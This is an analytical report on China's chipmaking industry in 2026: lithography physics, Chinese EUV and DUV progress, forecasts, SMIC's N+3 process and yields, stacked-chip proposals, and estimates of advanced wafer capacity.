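The 2026 call described China's chip industry as "small, scattered and weak", in a translation by the German technology site heise (*Lithography systems*). China has more than 100 developers of chip-design software, about 3,600 chip designers and over 180 makers of equipment for wafer factories, according to TrendForce's *“China’s ASML” by 2030?* (2026). Many of them make similar products and compete for the same customers, while the government spreads its money among them. The call's authors wanted mergers and a few much larger companies.

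They also complained that chipmakers and their suppliers had no good way to share the risk of trying new equipment. A chipmaker that tests an unproven Chinese machine may ruin its wafers, but the machine's maker cannot find the faults until somebody runs wafers through it. They therefore proposed public platforms with the most advanced manufacturing processes, where companies could test machines, materials and software.

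They named three areas where American restrictions hurt most. The first was electronic design automation (EDA), the software that engineers use to lay out and check a chip's billions of transistors. The others were silicon wafers and manufacturing equipment, especially EUV lithography machines.

The authors wrote that Chinese institutions had made breakthroughs in EUV light sources that use lasers, in optics, and in wafer stages, which hold the wafer and move it under the light. China still had to combine these into a working machine. ASML's EUV machine has 100,000 components from 5,000 suppliers, and the authors described ASML as "merely" the integrator. They wanted the government to create a Chinese equivalent of ASML with control over money and staff at many institutions.

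ASML does more than that description suggests. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, points out that ASML bought its light-source supplier in 2013, owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics, and bars its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. Its biggest customers, TSMC, Intel and Samsung, also invested in ASML to keep its EUV work going. This strengthens the case for giving a Chinese integrator real authority, but such a company would also need excellent suppliers and demanding customers.

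The call's goals for 2030 were modest by international standards. By then, China was to consolidate its own 28 nm production, achieve stable production at 14 nm, and start testing a 7 nm line that used only Chinese equipment. TSMC plans to start making chips four full generations beyond 7 nm at the end of 2028, so heise concluded that the Chinese industry did not expect to catch up by 2030.

Even these goals may overestimate China's current capabilities. "Consolidate" implies that China can already make 28 nm chips entirely with its own machines, and heise cites earlier reports that SMEE has had a suitable machine since late 2023. But those reports go back to a shareholder's announcement that soon disappeared from the internet, and SMEE has never deployed the machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

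### What the authors' institutions stood to gain

Naura was the world's fifth-largest maker of chipmaking equipment by 2025 sales, so it would gain from both public spending and mergers that favoured large companies. By August 2026 it had begun developing its first lithography tools, so Zhao may have been asking the government to support a market that Naura was about to enter. Empyrean would benefit from spending on design software. YMTC buys chipmaking equipment and needs Chinese suppliers to improve, since about half its factory equipment came from American companies before the United States restricted sales to it in 2022.

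The academic authors could expect more research funding. Two authors work at a chip technology centre in Beijing, the kind of organisation that might run one of the proposed public platforms. None of the 13 listed an affiliation with either of China's two main lithography companies, SMEE and the Huawei-linked start-up Yuliangsheng. Those companies had the most to lose from a merger that put someone else in charge of their work.

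People who want public money may exaggerate progress as well as weakness. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that Chinese companies, universities and local governments overstate their achievements because good news wins them recognition and funding from Beijing. The article by Wang and colleagues cited both breakthroughs in components, which suggested that more money would be well spent, and the unsolved problem of integration, which explained why China needed to spend it.

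The call did not embarrass the authorities. The state-owned *China Daily* covered it approvingly in *Leading executives call for Chinese tech self-sufficiency plan* (Ma, 2026), but left out the phrase "small, scattered and weak".

### How small a pattern a machine can print

Three numbers determine the finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in a single exposure:

smallest half-pitch = k<sub>1</sub> × wavelength / numerical aperture

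The pitch is the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern. When the lines and the gaps between them are equally wide, half the pitch is the width of one line. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer, and a wider cone carries finer detail. The factor k<sub>1</sub> covers the rest of the process, including the mask design, the angle of the light and the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Engineers try to lower k<sub>1</sub>, but it cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

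For immersion DUV, with a k<sub>1</sub> of 0.28 and an aperture of 1.35, the smallest printable lines are 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nm, wide. A lens in air cannot have an aperture above 1, and the best dry machines reach about 0.93, which gives 58 nm with the same k<sub>1</sub>. The layer of water between lens and wafer therefore makes the smallest printable lines almost a third narrower.

For EUV, with a k<sub>1</sub> of 0.3 and an aperture of 0.33, the result is 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 12 nm. EUV optics collect a much narrower cone of light, but the wavelength is 14 times shorter. They use mirrors instead of lenses because glass absorbs EUV light. Air absorbs it too, so the whole process has to take place in a vacuum. Each mirror absorbs about 30% of the light that reaches it, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections. An EUV machine therefore needs an extremely powerful light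 source.

A machine with a half-pitch limit of 40 nm can make a "28 nm" chip because the tightest wires in that generation repeat about every 90 nm, a half-pitch of 45 nm. On a typical 7 nm chip, the tightest wires repeat about every 40 nm. That is a half-pitch of 20 nm, half the smallest that immersion DUV can print in one exposure.

### Multipatterning and alignment

Chipmakers get around this limit with multipatterning, in which they build one fine pattern from several coarser ones. In the simplest version, they print and etch every second line, then print and etch the remaining lines in the gaps. Two exposures with a pitch of 80 nm thus produce a pattern with a pitch of 40 nm.

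Another version needs only one exposure for the lines. The factory coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the line, which leaves two narrow lines in place of one. Repeating the process produces four. The factory still needs further exposures to cut the lines to the right lengths. SMIC makes its 7 nm chips by multipatterning on imported ASML machines.

Every extra step takes time and can introduce defects. When a pattern takes two exposures, the second also has to line up precisely with the first. Suppose the lines and gaps should all be 20 nm wide, but the second set of lines is printed 5 nm too far right. Half the gaps grow to 25 nm and the others shrink to 15 nm, so neighbouring wires are more likely to touch.

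ASML's best immersion machines keep this error, called overlay, to 2.5 nm. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract for a machine with a specified overlay of 15 nm. An error that large would take up three-quarters of a 20 nm gap. SMEE designed the machine for much coarser patterns, so its overlay doesn't show how good SMEE's best experimental work is. But the contract was the most recent indication of what SMEE could deliver to a customer.

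### Wafers per hour

Mass production requires a lithography machine that is fast as well as precise. The city of Hangzhou announced an electron-beam machine that could reportedly draw lines 8 nm wide, finer than the 12 nm in the EUV example, and Chinese media presented it as a way around the export controls. But CSIS explains that the machine draws each pattern point by point, while an ordinary lithography machine projects a large part of the pattern at once. This makes electron beams far too slow for mass production, though they are useful for research and for making masks.

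Ordinary lithography machines also vary in speed and reliability. If each wafer needs 30 immersion exposures, an ASML machine that exposes 330 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time could complete about 7,100 wafers in a 30-day month. A machine that exposes 100 an hour and works half the time would complete 1,200. Twenty of the slower machines would do about as much as three or four of ASML's.

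Slow machines would still be useful. If half of the Ascend 950 dies on each wafer worked, 1,200 wafers a month would yield enough dies for about 500,000 Huawei chips a year, though Huawei would also need memory for them. Poor overlay would do more harm than low speed because it could prevent most of the dies from working.

### Are China's EUV components ready?

The best evidence on Chinese EUV machines, a Reuters investigation from December 2025, described a prototype in Shenzhen that a government project had completed early that year. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) summarises the findings. The machine filled almost an entire factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

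The prototype supports the authors' view that China has not solved integration. It fits less well with their claims about components, because the Shenzhen team salvaged parts from old ASML machines and bought others secondhand. About 100 recent graduates were taking components apart to learn how to copy them, and people in the project told Reuters that the work would have been almost impossible without former ASML employees. The team may have used foreign parts only to get a test machine running quickly, but it would have needed them less if Chinese parts had been ready.

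Light sources are the component with the most published figures. Landau Flint, a company founded in 2024 on research from Tsinghua University, exhibited a prototype at an industrial fair in Shanghai in 2026. It uses a laser to heat material into a plasma that emits EUV light. According to the Russian-language report *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии*, the company lists an output of more than 15 watts and over 100 hours of continuous operation for its smaller model. It has so far demonstrated only the working principle of a more powerful model.

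ASML's production machines have sources of about 600 watts. At 15 watts, the same exposure would take 40 times as long. Landau Flint's staff said series production was three to five years away and that the main tasks were raising the power and keeping the source stable for long periods. In the meantime, the company can probably sell weak sources for research. SMIC's investment arm is among its backers, so at least one part of the SMIC group thinks the work is promising.

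Other Chinese groups are further along by some measures. A team at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different design that combines a laser with an electrical discharge. Lin Nan, who worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021, leads a group whose source turns 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light. Commercial use requires about 5.5%, according to Tom's Hardware.

"Breakthrough" is a fair word for these results if it means a source that works in a laboratory. But even a Chinese integrator with complete authority over all three groups would not have a source it could use in a production machine. Wang and colleagues were right that integration was missing, but they made the component problem sound closer to being solved than it was.

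The case for merging the groups is also uncertain. Having several teams work on the same component can waste money, but if one design fails, another may succeed. ASML tried xenon in its light source before switching to tin droplets. China can skip that experiment because ASML's choices are now public, so it has less reason than ASML had to fund many alternatives. It may still want to fund more than one design, since nobody in China has yet made ASML's design work at full power.

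### The immersion machines of 2026

The authors also claimed that China needed to combine its scattered lithography teams, and this claim soon had a partial test. On 27 July, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* cited two people who said a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines. The next day, Potkin (2026), writing for Reuters, cited one person who identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group.

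Aishengna is a state-owned company with registered capital of 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion. It is close to what the executives requested because it has taken in engineers from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The company dates from August 2023, two and a half years before the executives' article, so the government had begun to act on the idea well before they asked for it in public. Tom's Hardware nonetheless describes Aishengna as apparently the first product of the industry's pressure to consolidate.

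Aishengna reportedly planned to build about five machines in 2026, which is few for "mass production", and 20 in 2027. ASML delivered 131 immersion systems in 2025, according to Hartware's *China startet Serienfertigung eigener DUV-Lithographiesysteme* (2026), and intended to increase its capacity by 30% in 2027. ASML's shares nevertheless fell by more than 7% on the news. Potkin reported no immediate commercial threat, so investors may have been worried about later years.

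The reported machines can print the features of a 28 nm chip in one exposure and reach 7 nm with multipatterning. The formula suggests that any good immersion machine could do this, so the claim is plausible but not very informative. Nobody has published the machines' speed, overlay or reliability, or shown one in public. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reports that they trail ASML's in performance, reliability and build quality.

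The information came from anonymous sources, not from a company or city announcing its own success, so CSIS's warning about boastful announcements applies less directly. Anonymous sources can still have the same motives.

Components again appear to have been the main constraint. Some critical parts still came from Japan, and supplier delays limited production in 2026. Combining the engineering teams had produced a machine, but not a supply chain that could support many of them. Chinese suppliers also have less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive coatings used in immersion lithography, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. A factory would therefore need imported coatings even to use a completely Chinese machine.

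SMEE presented new machines for chip factories and packaging in November. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports the company's claim that more than 90% of key components in the factory machines are Chinese and that the machines are moving into volume production. They appear to be dry machines, the only kind SMEE is known to have sold. Dry machines are useful for older chips and for the less demanding layers of newer ones, but they do not replace ASML's immersion machines. Even with a 90% share, SMEE still depends on foreign companies for the remaining key components, and a single missing part can stop production.

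SMEE has made progress of this kind before without winning many customers. It built its first 90 nm dry machine in 2011, and AI Futures Project found no commercial sales since. Tom's Hardware, however, reports that such a machine was in mass production by May 2025. Chinese suppliers won 18% of the country's lithography purchases in 2025, mostly for older chips and packaging, compared with more than 40% each in etching and deposition.

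The government has given the authors only part of what they wanted. The March 2026 roadmap promised faster development of "key equipment" but did not name lithography machines. The full five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel. That wording allows the government to pool funding, as the authors proposed, without committing to a Chinese ASML.

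### Does any chipmaker use the machines?

There is no good evidence that a chipmaker has used a Chinese immersion machine for commercial production. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing one from Yuliangsheng and hoped to add it to a production line from 2027. Aishengna's first customers are the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. They will first test how well the machines work, which can take months.

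Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to rely on domestic lithography machines. One Chinese executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that academics, not industrial engineers, had verified the machines and that no chipmaker had dared to use them. A company that can buy an ASML machine, or keep one running, usually gets more working chips from it than from a Chinese one. China can still import one older immersion model capable of 7 nm production, subject to Dutch controls.

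Since the end of 2025, the government has therefore required chipmakers adding capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. But if the rule applies to total purchases, a factory could meet it with Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning tools and still import its lithography machines.

American policy could give Chinese chipmakers a stronger reason to buy Chinese machines. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban sales of immersion machines to the main Chinese chipmakers and stop ASML from servicing the ones they already own. If it became law, SMIC would have to seriously consider Chinese machines even if they were much worse. Aishengna would then have a customer willing to put up with faults while it learned to fix them, which Chinese suppliers had lacked, according to the 2026 call.

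### Forecasts for Chinese lithography

A month before the July reports, AI Futures Project predicted commercial-scale immersion DUV in the mid-2030s, meaning large-scale production of 7 nm chips on Chinese machines. ChinaTechNews contrasted this forecast with the machines due for delivery within months. The two are compatible, because the July reports were about the first machines to leave a factory.

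The forecast uses ASML's history as a guide in two ways. One method adds the time the world's industry took to the date China started. The first DUV research tool appeared in 1988, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production with immersion DUV in 2018, 30 years later. SMEE started in 2002, so China would reach the same point in 2032. ASML sold its first DUV machine in 1991 and SMEE sold its first in 2011, and counting from those sales gives 2038.

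The other method compares China's best current machine with the most similar ASML machine. The group judged that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype was similar to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML produced a model capable of 7 nm eight years later, and TSMC reached commercial 7 nm production three years after that. At the same pace, China would reach 7 nm with its own machines between 2033 and 2036.

If the machines that Aishengna began making in 2026 match ASML's NXT:1950i, the July news moves the method's result only a year earlier, to between 2032 and 2035. ASML first shipped the NXT:1950i in 2009, and several analysts have compared Yuliangsheng's design to it.

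A September forecast from the Swiss bank UBS sounds more optimistic about DUV. UBS expected China to produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, but thought EUV unlikely within a decade. Its analyst Francois-Xavier Bouvignies wrote that Chinese companies "seem to be at a similar stage to ASML in 2004", according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. UBS relied partly on a surge in Chinese patents, especially for light sources. Patents are weak evidence of working machines, since a company can patent an idea years before it has a reliable product.

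| Source | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (goals) | stable 14 nm production and a 7 nm trial line by 2030 | integrated machine by 2030 |
| Dylan Patel, chip analyst | fully Chinese machines by 2030 | pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| UBS | high-volume production of machines, 2028–2031 | unlikely before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | large-scale production of 7 nm chips, 2032–2038 | large-scale production of 5 nm chips, 2037–2044 |

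The two forecasts appear to disagree mostly because they refer to different milestones. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004 and the NXT:1950i, a good machine for 28 nm chips, in 2009. That five-year gap matches UBS's upper limit. ASML's customers took another nine years to reach large-scale 7 nm production. The two forecasts are also close on EUV. ASML began mass-producing EUV machines about 15 years after 2004, and the same interval from 2026 would take China to 2041.

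Patel's prediction is also less bold than it looks, because "pre-commercial" is a broad term. It could describe ASML's EUV machines from 2006 to 2019, and under a loose definition it already describes the Shenzhen prototype. His forecast for fully Chinese DUV machines is harder to meet, given how much Aishengna still imports from Japan.

The more important disagreement is about whether China will need as long as ASML did. Chinese engineers already know which designs worked. They can take apart ASML machines, hire former ASML employees and perhaps use secrets that Chinese hackers have stolen. AI could help them write the millions of lines of code that an EUV machine needs and replace some experiments with simulations. AI Futures Project lists all of these as reasons its dates could be too late. Its estimates also rest on one company's experience, so the true uncertainty is wider than its ranges.

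However, copying helps most with invention, and ASML spent well over a decade turning working EUV machines into ones its customers could use profitably. That stage requires skilled chipmakers to run large numbers of wafers. SMIC has less experience than TSMC had, and export controls restrict the other advanced tools it would need for testing. Aishengna could therefore reach the goal of a 7 nm trial line by 2030 without moving faster than ASML did, but it would have about four years to get from its first test machines to a line with no foreign equipment.

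## SMIC and the limits of manufacturing without EUV

Until Chinese lithography machines are good enough for mass production, SMIC has to make Huawei's chips on the immersion machines it bought from ASML. SMIC discloses very little about how well this works. The best evidence comes from laboratories that buy Huawei's phones and cut up the chips inside.

### What SMIC tells investors

In November 2026, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, predicted that chip factories would be severely short of capacity in 2027 and remain short until the middle or second half of 2028. After that, he said, the supply of AI-related memory might match demand, but computing chips could still be scarce. Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* reports that 90.8% of SMIC's record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion came from China.

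Zhao credited demand for AI-related chips, naming power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. Data centres need these alongside accelerators, but factories usually make them on much older processes. SMIC's action plan for 2026 also highlights progress on older processes, at 28 nm and 65 nm, according to TrendForce.

SMIC breaks its revenue down by region, application and wafer size, but not by process node, as TSMC does every quarter. Outside estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity range from under 20,000 wafers a month to 70,000 or more. AnySilicon, an industry site, puts its total capacity in mid-2026 at 1.097 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month. That is equivalent to about 490,000 of the 12-inch wafers used for advanced chips, which have 2.25 times the area. The total does not help narrow the range of estimates, since advanced wafers could plausibly make up either 4% or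 14% of it.

SMIC has good reason to keep quiet, because announcing a success at 7 nm could lead Washington to tighten controls on the machines and parts SMIC still imports. The China Semiconductor Industry Association also advised its members in 2024 to be careful when discussing the industry with foreigners, according to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026). As a result, there are few official figures for testing either gloomy or confident claims. When the industry commentator Xiang Ligang told the *Global Times* in November that 7 nm was progressing steadily and that the gap with the frontier was "no longer wide", he could not point to any SMIC data.

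SMIC's factories ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter, and Zhao said the company had slowed its engineering and research wafers to meet urgent orders (聯合新聞網's *中芯趙海軍：預計2026年營收超過120億美元 年增近3成* (2026)). Factories run such wafers to find and fix defects, so SMIC faces the same choice between customers and research that Lin Junyang described at Alibaba. The slowdown may have affected advanced chips, but Zhao did not say which processes lost wafers. He planned to run more engineering and research wafers in the fourth quarter.

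Outsiders also have to infer who gets SMIC's advanced chips. Huawei is the main customer, but American Affairs reports that by late 2025 SMIC had agreed to give a limited share of its capacity to other Chinese designers, including Biren, MetaX and Moore Threads, which cannot use TSMC because of American sanctions.

### How a laboratory measures a chip

In December 2025, TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart and sells its findings, examined the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone. Observers had disagreed about whether SMIC had made it on a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved version of its existing 7 nm process, N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified a new process, N+3, which extends the 7 nm technology.

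*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a similar analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Engineers remove the memory from the top of the processor and photograph the bare die to see how much space each part of the design takes up. They then cut thin slices through the transistors in two perpendicular directions and examine them with an electron microscope.

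The most useful measurements are the distances between repeating features. Chip designers arrange transistors in rows of standard cells. The height of a row is the cell height, and the spacing of the transistors along it is the gate pitch. Multiplying the two gives a unit of area, and the smaller this area, the more transistors fit on the die. SemiAnalysis expresses density as a single number by taking a weighted average of two common circuits, a simple logic gate (60%) and a memory element called a flip-flop (40%).

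In the slices, the narrowest wires in the Kirin 9030 repeat every 32.5 nm, and their widths alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm. This is consistent with SMIC having used quadruple patterning, in which a factory turns each printed line into four.

Small differences in these measurements may not mean much, because the features are only a few nanometres wide and SemiAnalysis measured them on a handful of slices. At one point its engineers thought they had found an unusual type of logic, until a chemical analysis showed that they had cut into a neighbouring block of memory. A laboratory also cannot tell from the working chip in a finished phone how many others SMIC threw away, or how many SMIC makes each month.

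SemiAnalysis used the article to advertise its new laboratory and criticised its competitor TechInsights, but the two companies agree that N+3 is not a true 5 nm process.

### N+3 compared with TSMC's processes

N+2 first appeared in 2023, in Huawei's Kirin 9000S. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* mentions reports that N+2 closely copies N7, the process with which TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018. From N+2 to N+3, SMIC reduced both the cell height and the gate pitch by 9.5%, which shrinks a cell's area by 18%.

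The table is based mainly on SemiAnalysis's measurements and projections. The N+2 density is calculated from its cell size, and the N3P density comes from Epoch AI.

| Process | Gate pitch × cell height, nm | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 63 × 252 | about 93 |
| TSMC N6 (improved 7 nm) | 57 × 240 | 108 |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 × 228 | 113 |
| TSMC N5 (5 nm) | | about 138 |
| SMIC N+4 (projected) | 54 × 198 | 138 |
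| SMIC N+5 (projected) | 53 × 170 | 164 |
| TSMC N3P (3 nm) | | 224 |

SMIC's N+3 process is slightly denser than TSMC's N6, even though TSMC uses EUV for N6 and SMIC has no EUV machines. But N+3 still has 18% fewer transistors per square millimetre than TSMC's N5, which Apple and Huawei were using in 2020. TechInsights also found it "significantly less scaled" than Samsung's 5 nm process. TSMC has since moved to 3 nm and then to N2, its 2 nm generation, which AMD uses for the top die of its MI450X accelerator. TSMC aims to have A16, its next process, in production by 2028 and A14 by 2029.

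SMIC leads Intel on one measurement: its narrowest wires are closer together than those in Intel's newest processors, which repeat every 36 nm. Ahmad and Wagner make this comparison in their title but call it cherry-picked. These wires only connect transistors within a cell, and Intel can place them farther apart because it supplies power from the back of the chip.

Chips with similar density can still differ in performance. At about 4.5 watts, the power used by the fastest core in the Kirin 9030, a core from Apple's M1, a 5 nm chip from 2020, does 57% more integer work. Part of this difference comes from Apple's design rather than SMIC's process, but a denser and more efficient process also lets designers build larger cores.

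SemiAnalysis thinks SMIC could reach 5 nm density without EUV. The N+4 in the table would need shorter cells and quadruple patterning on more layers, which would add exposures and chances for misalignment. N+5 would also need power connections on the back of the wafer. SMIC has not published plans for either process. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use N+4 for the Ascend 970 in late 2028, eight years after TSMC's N5 reached customers. Huawei tends to put new processes into phones first, so the gap might be a year shorter. But SMIC was only about five years behind TSMC when it introduced N+2, so the gap would still have grown.

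### How many chips on a wafer work?

A denser process is worth little if most of the chips fail. Take a logic die of 665 square millimetres, the size in Huawei's Ascend 910C. By area alone, 106 of them would fit on a 300 mm wafer, but rectangular dies leave gaps around the edge of a round wafer. A standard approximation allows for this:

dies per wafer ≈ πr²/A − πd/√(2A) ≈ 106 − 26 = 80

Here r is the wafer's radius, d its diameter and A the area of the die.

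SMIC does not publish its yields, so the next step relies on assumptions. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's phone dies work, which would imply a yield of about 18% for these larger dies. The analyst TP Huang, cited by American Affairs, instead assumed 30 good dies per wafer for AI chips, which would be a yield of 38% at this size. The table shows what each assumption means for an accelerator like the 910C, which needs two dies.

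| Assumption | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Accelerators per wafer | Accelerators a year from 10,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of phone dies work | 18% | 14 | 7 | 840,000 |
| 30 good dies per wafer | 38% | 30 | 15 | 1.8 million |

Packaging failures reduce both totals. If 80% of packages work, as Epoch AI assumed for the 910C, yearly output falls to about 670,000 or 1.4 million. But accelerators contain many identical cores, so a designer can switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip. This makes the usable yield higher than the share of chips with no defects.

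The difference between the two assumptions is larger than the benefit of a new process. Moving from N+3 to N+4 would put about 21% more transistors on a die of the same size. If SMIC got 30 good dies from each N+3 wafer, it would need only 25 from each N+4 wafer to get the same number of working transistors. A fall in yield from 38% to 31% would therefore cancel the gain, and N+4 wafers would also take longer to make.

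Outsiders know little about SMIC's actual yields, and what they know is discouraging. American Affairs describes the yields as low and inconsistent because SMIC uses ASML's machines beyond their intended capabilities. The technology site 3DTested reports that Rajesh Krishnamurthy, the TechInsights analyst who wrote about the Kirin 9030, expected significant yield problems with N+3. Neither source gives a yield figure.

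### Wei Shaojun's proposal to use 14 nm chips

If smaller transistors are this difficult to make, China could try to get more out of larger ones. Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor who heads the chip-design branch of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, is the best-known advocate of this approach. Wei has also been pessimistic about China's prospects, having said earlier that the country could not achieve the goals of its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan.

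In a speech in November 2025, translated in Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert:domestic 14 nm logic and 18 nm DRAM processes*, Wei said that China had only about a seventh of America's computing power. Epoch AI later found the same ratio by counting chips by location. Wei said China should "decisively abandon the U.S. technological route". He proposed bonding a 14 nm logic die directly to 18 nm DRAM, the ordinary type of computer memory, and using software to reconfigure the chip for each task. He said this could match Nvidia's 4 nm chips. TrendForce (2025), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports more cautiously that the design could approach them, given high-performance memory, an advanced architecture and an entirely Chinese supply chain.

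The idea is sound in principle, because slow memory often holds AI chips back, especially during decode. Hybrid bonding joins the copper pads of two dies directly, without solder, which allows tens of thousands of connections or more per square millimetre. AMD uses it to attach extra memory to processors. According to *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* (Tom's Hardware), AMD's version carries 2.5 terabytes per second and uses 0.05 picojoules per bit. At that rate, the connection needs only one watt.

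There is also a Chinese precedent from 2022, when Alibaba's research academy and Tsinghua Unigroup reported a chip with 25 nm DRAM stacked on 55 nm logic. According to Semiconductor Digest, it ran part of a recommendation system nine times as fast as a general-purpose processor and over 300 times as efficiently. But a general-purpose processor is much easier to beat at this work than an Nvidia accelerator.

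Wei's figures do not support the claim that a single chip could match Nvidia's. He gave figures of 120 TFLOPS and 60 watts but did not state the number format. Nvidia's B200 uses 1,200 watts and reaches 10,000 TFLOPS with 4-bit numbers and about a quarter of that with 16-bit numbers. If Wei meant 16-bit numbers, about 21 of his chips would equal one B200 and use about as much power. If he meant 4-bit numbers, it would take 83 chips and four times the power.

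He also said that a computing centre capable of 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second would use 85% less energy with his chips than with traditional designs and cost 57% as much. The centre would need about 8.3 million of his chips, which would use 500 megawatts. B200s would need between 120 and 480 megawatts for the same theoretical speed, depending on the number format. Wei must have been comparing his design with much less efficient hardware, or assuming that its arithmetic units would spend far less time idle.

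### Heat, cost and memory

Tom's Hardware called the design hypothetical and found no evidence that China could build it. 3DTested's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* adds that Wei did not confirm whether anyone had made a working chip. The main engineering problems are heat, cost and memory.

Logic produces heat that has to escape through or around the memory, and DRAM loses stored data faster as it gets hotter, which limits how fast the logic can run. This may be why Wei proposed a 60-watt chip, but a customer needs many more chips at that power, and a network to connect them.

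Costs rise because bonding requires extremely precise alignment and can ruin good dies. China has some advantages. The memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its flash memory, and Epoch AI notes that export controls do not cover most of the equipment. Besi, a leading Dutch supplier, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. But flash memory tolerates defects and stays relatively cool, so YMTC's experience will help less with a stack that contains logic.

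Wei's design would avoid the shortage of HBM, but it would still need a lot of DRAM, which comes from the same factories. It might also have too little memory per chip. SemiAnalysis found that CXMT's newer DRAM stores about 0.3 gigabits per square millimetre. At that density, one layer covering a very large logic die of 800 square millimetres would hold about 30 gigabytes, and a layer of 18 nm DRAM would hold less. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has 144 gigabytes. Adding layers would increase capacity but worsen the heat and yield problems.

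The requirement for an entirely Chinese supply chain is just as demanding. In their 2026 call for a Chinese ASML, Wang Yangyuan and his co-authors hoped for stable 14 nm production by 2030. If Wei's chip appears before then, SMIC will probably make it on imported machines.

### The first stacked chip from Huawei

Huawei has gone further than Wei by selling a stacked chip, though it makes the logic on SMIC's best processes instead of 14 nm. TechNode (2026) reports that the Kirin 9050 Pro, released in September 2026, has two vertically connected layers. Huawei says the first phone to use the chip performs 42% better overall than its predecessor.

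The technology channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice the chip open, and Bùi summarises the results in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. One die, apparently made on N+3, does most of the computing. The other, apparently made on N+2, holds the memory caches and external connections. Each major part of the processor spans both dies, so a core can sit directly above its own cache. About 80,000 vertical wires carry power and signals through the lower die, and the space around them takes up 8% of its usable area. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed which processes they used.

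The chip is good evidence that Chinese companies can bond logic dies and sell the result in an expensive phone, but it does not show that they could do so cheaply or with the much larger and hotter dies of an AI accelerator.

Stacking also makes density figures hard to compare. Huawei counts the transistors in both layers but only the area of one. It aims to reach 400 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, which it calls equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. On SemiAnalysis's scale, the target is 295 million. Counted in the same way, AMD's MI450X, which stacks TSMC's N2 on N3P, reaches about 460 million in 2026. Stacking therefore helps China make better chips than SMIC could print in one layer, but it narrows the gap only if TSMC's customers don't stack their chips as well.

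### How many advanced wafers does China make?

Estimates of China's advanced chipmaking capacity differ several-fold. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites figures from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. 3DTested gives projections in an article about SemiAnalysis's research, and Improve the News quotes UBS. All figures are in wafers per month.

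| Source | What it covers | Recent level | Plan or forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei | output of the whole country | under 20,000 in early 2026 | 100,000 in one to two years, then 500,000 more by 2030 | unnamed sources |
| 3DTested | SMIC's capacity | 45,000 at the end of 2025 | 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027 | analysts' projection |
| American Affairs | SMIC's two advanced factories in Shanghai | one factory probably at 35,000 in 2025 | 70,000 | ASML machines SMIC has obtained |
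| American Affairs | capacity of the whole country | | close to 100,000 at the end of 2026 | SMIC plus new Hua Hong and Huawei factories |
| UBS | target for the whole country | | 150,000 to 160,000 at the end of 2027 | discussions with the industry |

The estimates differ partly because Nikkei's sources described output while most of the others estimated capacity, and a factory can have machines installed long before it runs them at full speed. Sources may also define advanced chips differently.

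Nikkei's figure of under 20,000 wafers a month is consistent with a rough estimate of Huawei's demand. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which need 2.14 million dies. With 140 dies on a wafer and half of them working, that takes about 2,500 wafers a month. If Huawei also sells 40 million phones with SMIC processors and 70% of the phone dies work, the phones need another 10,000 wafers a month. The total of about 13,000 would leave some wafers for other chip designers, though both yields and the number of phones are assumptions.

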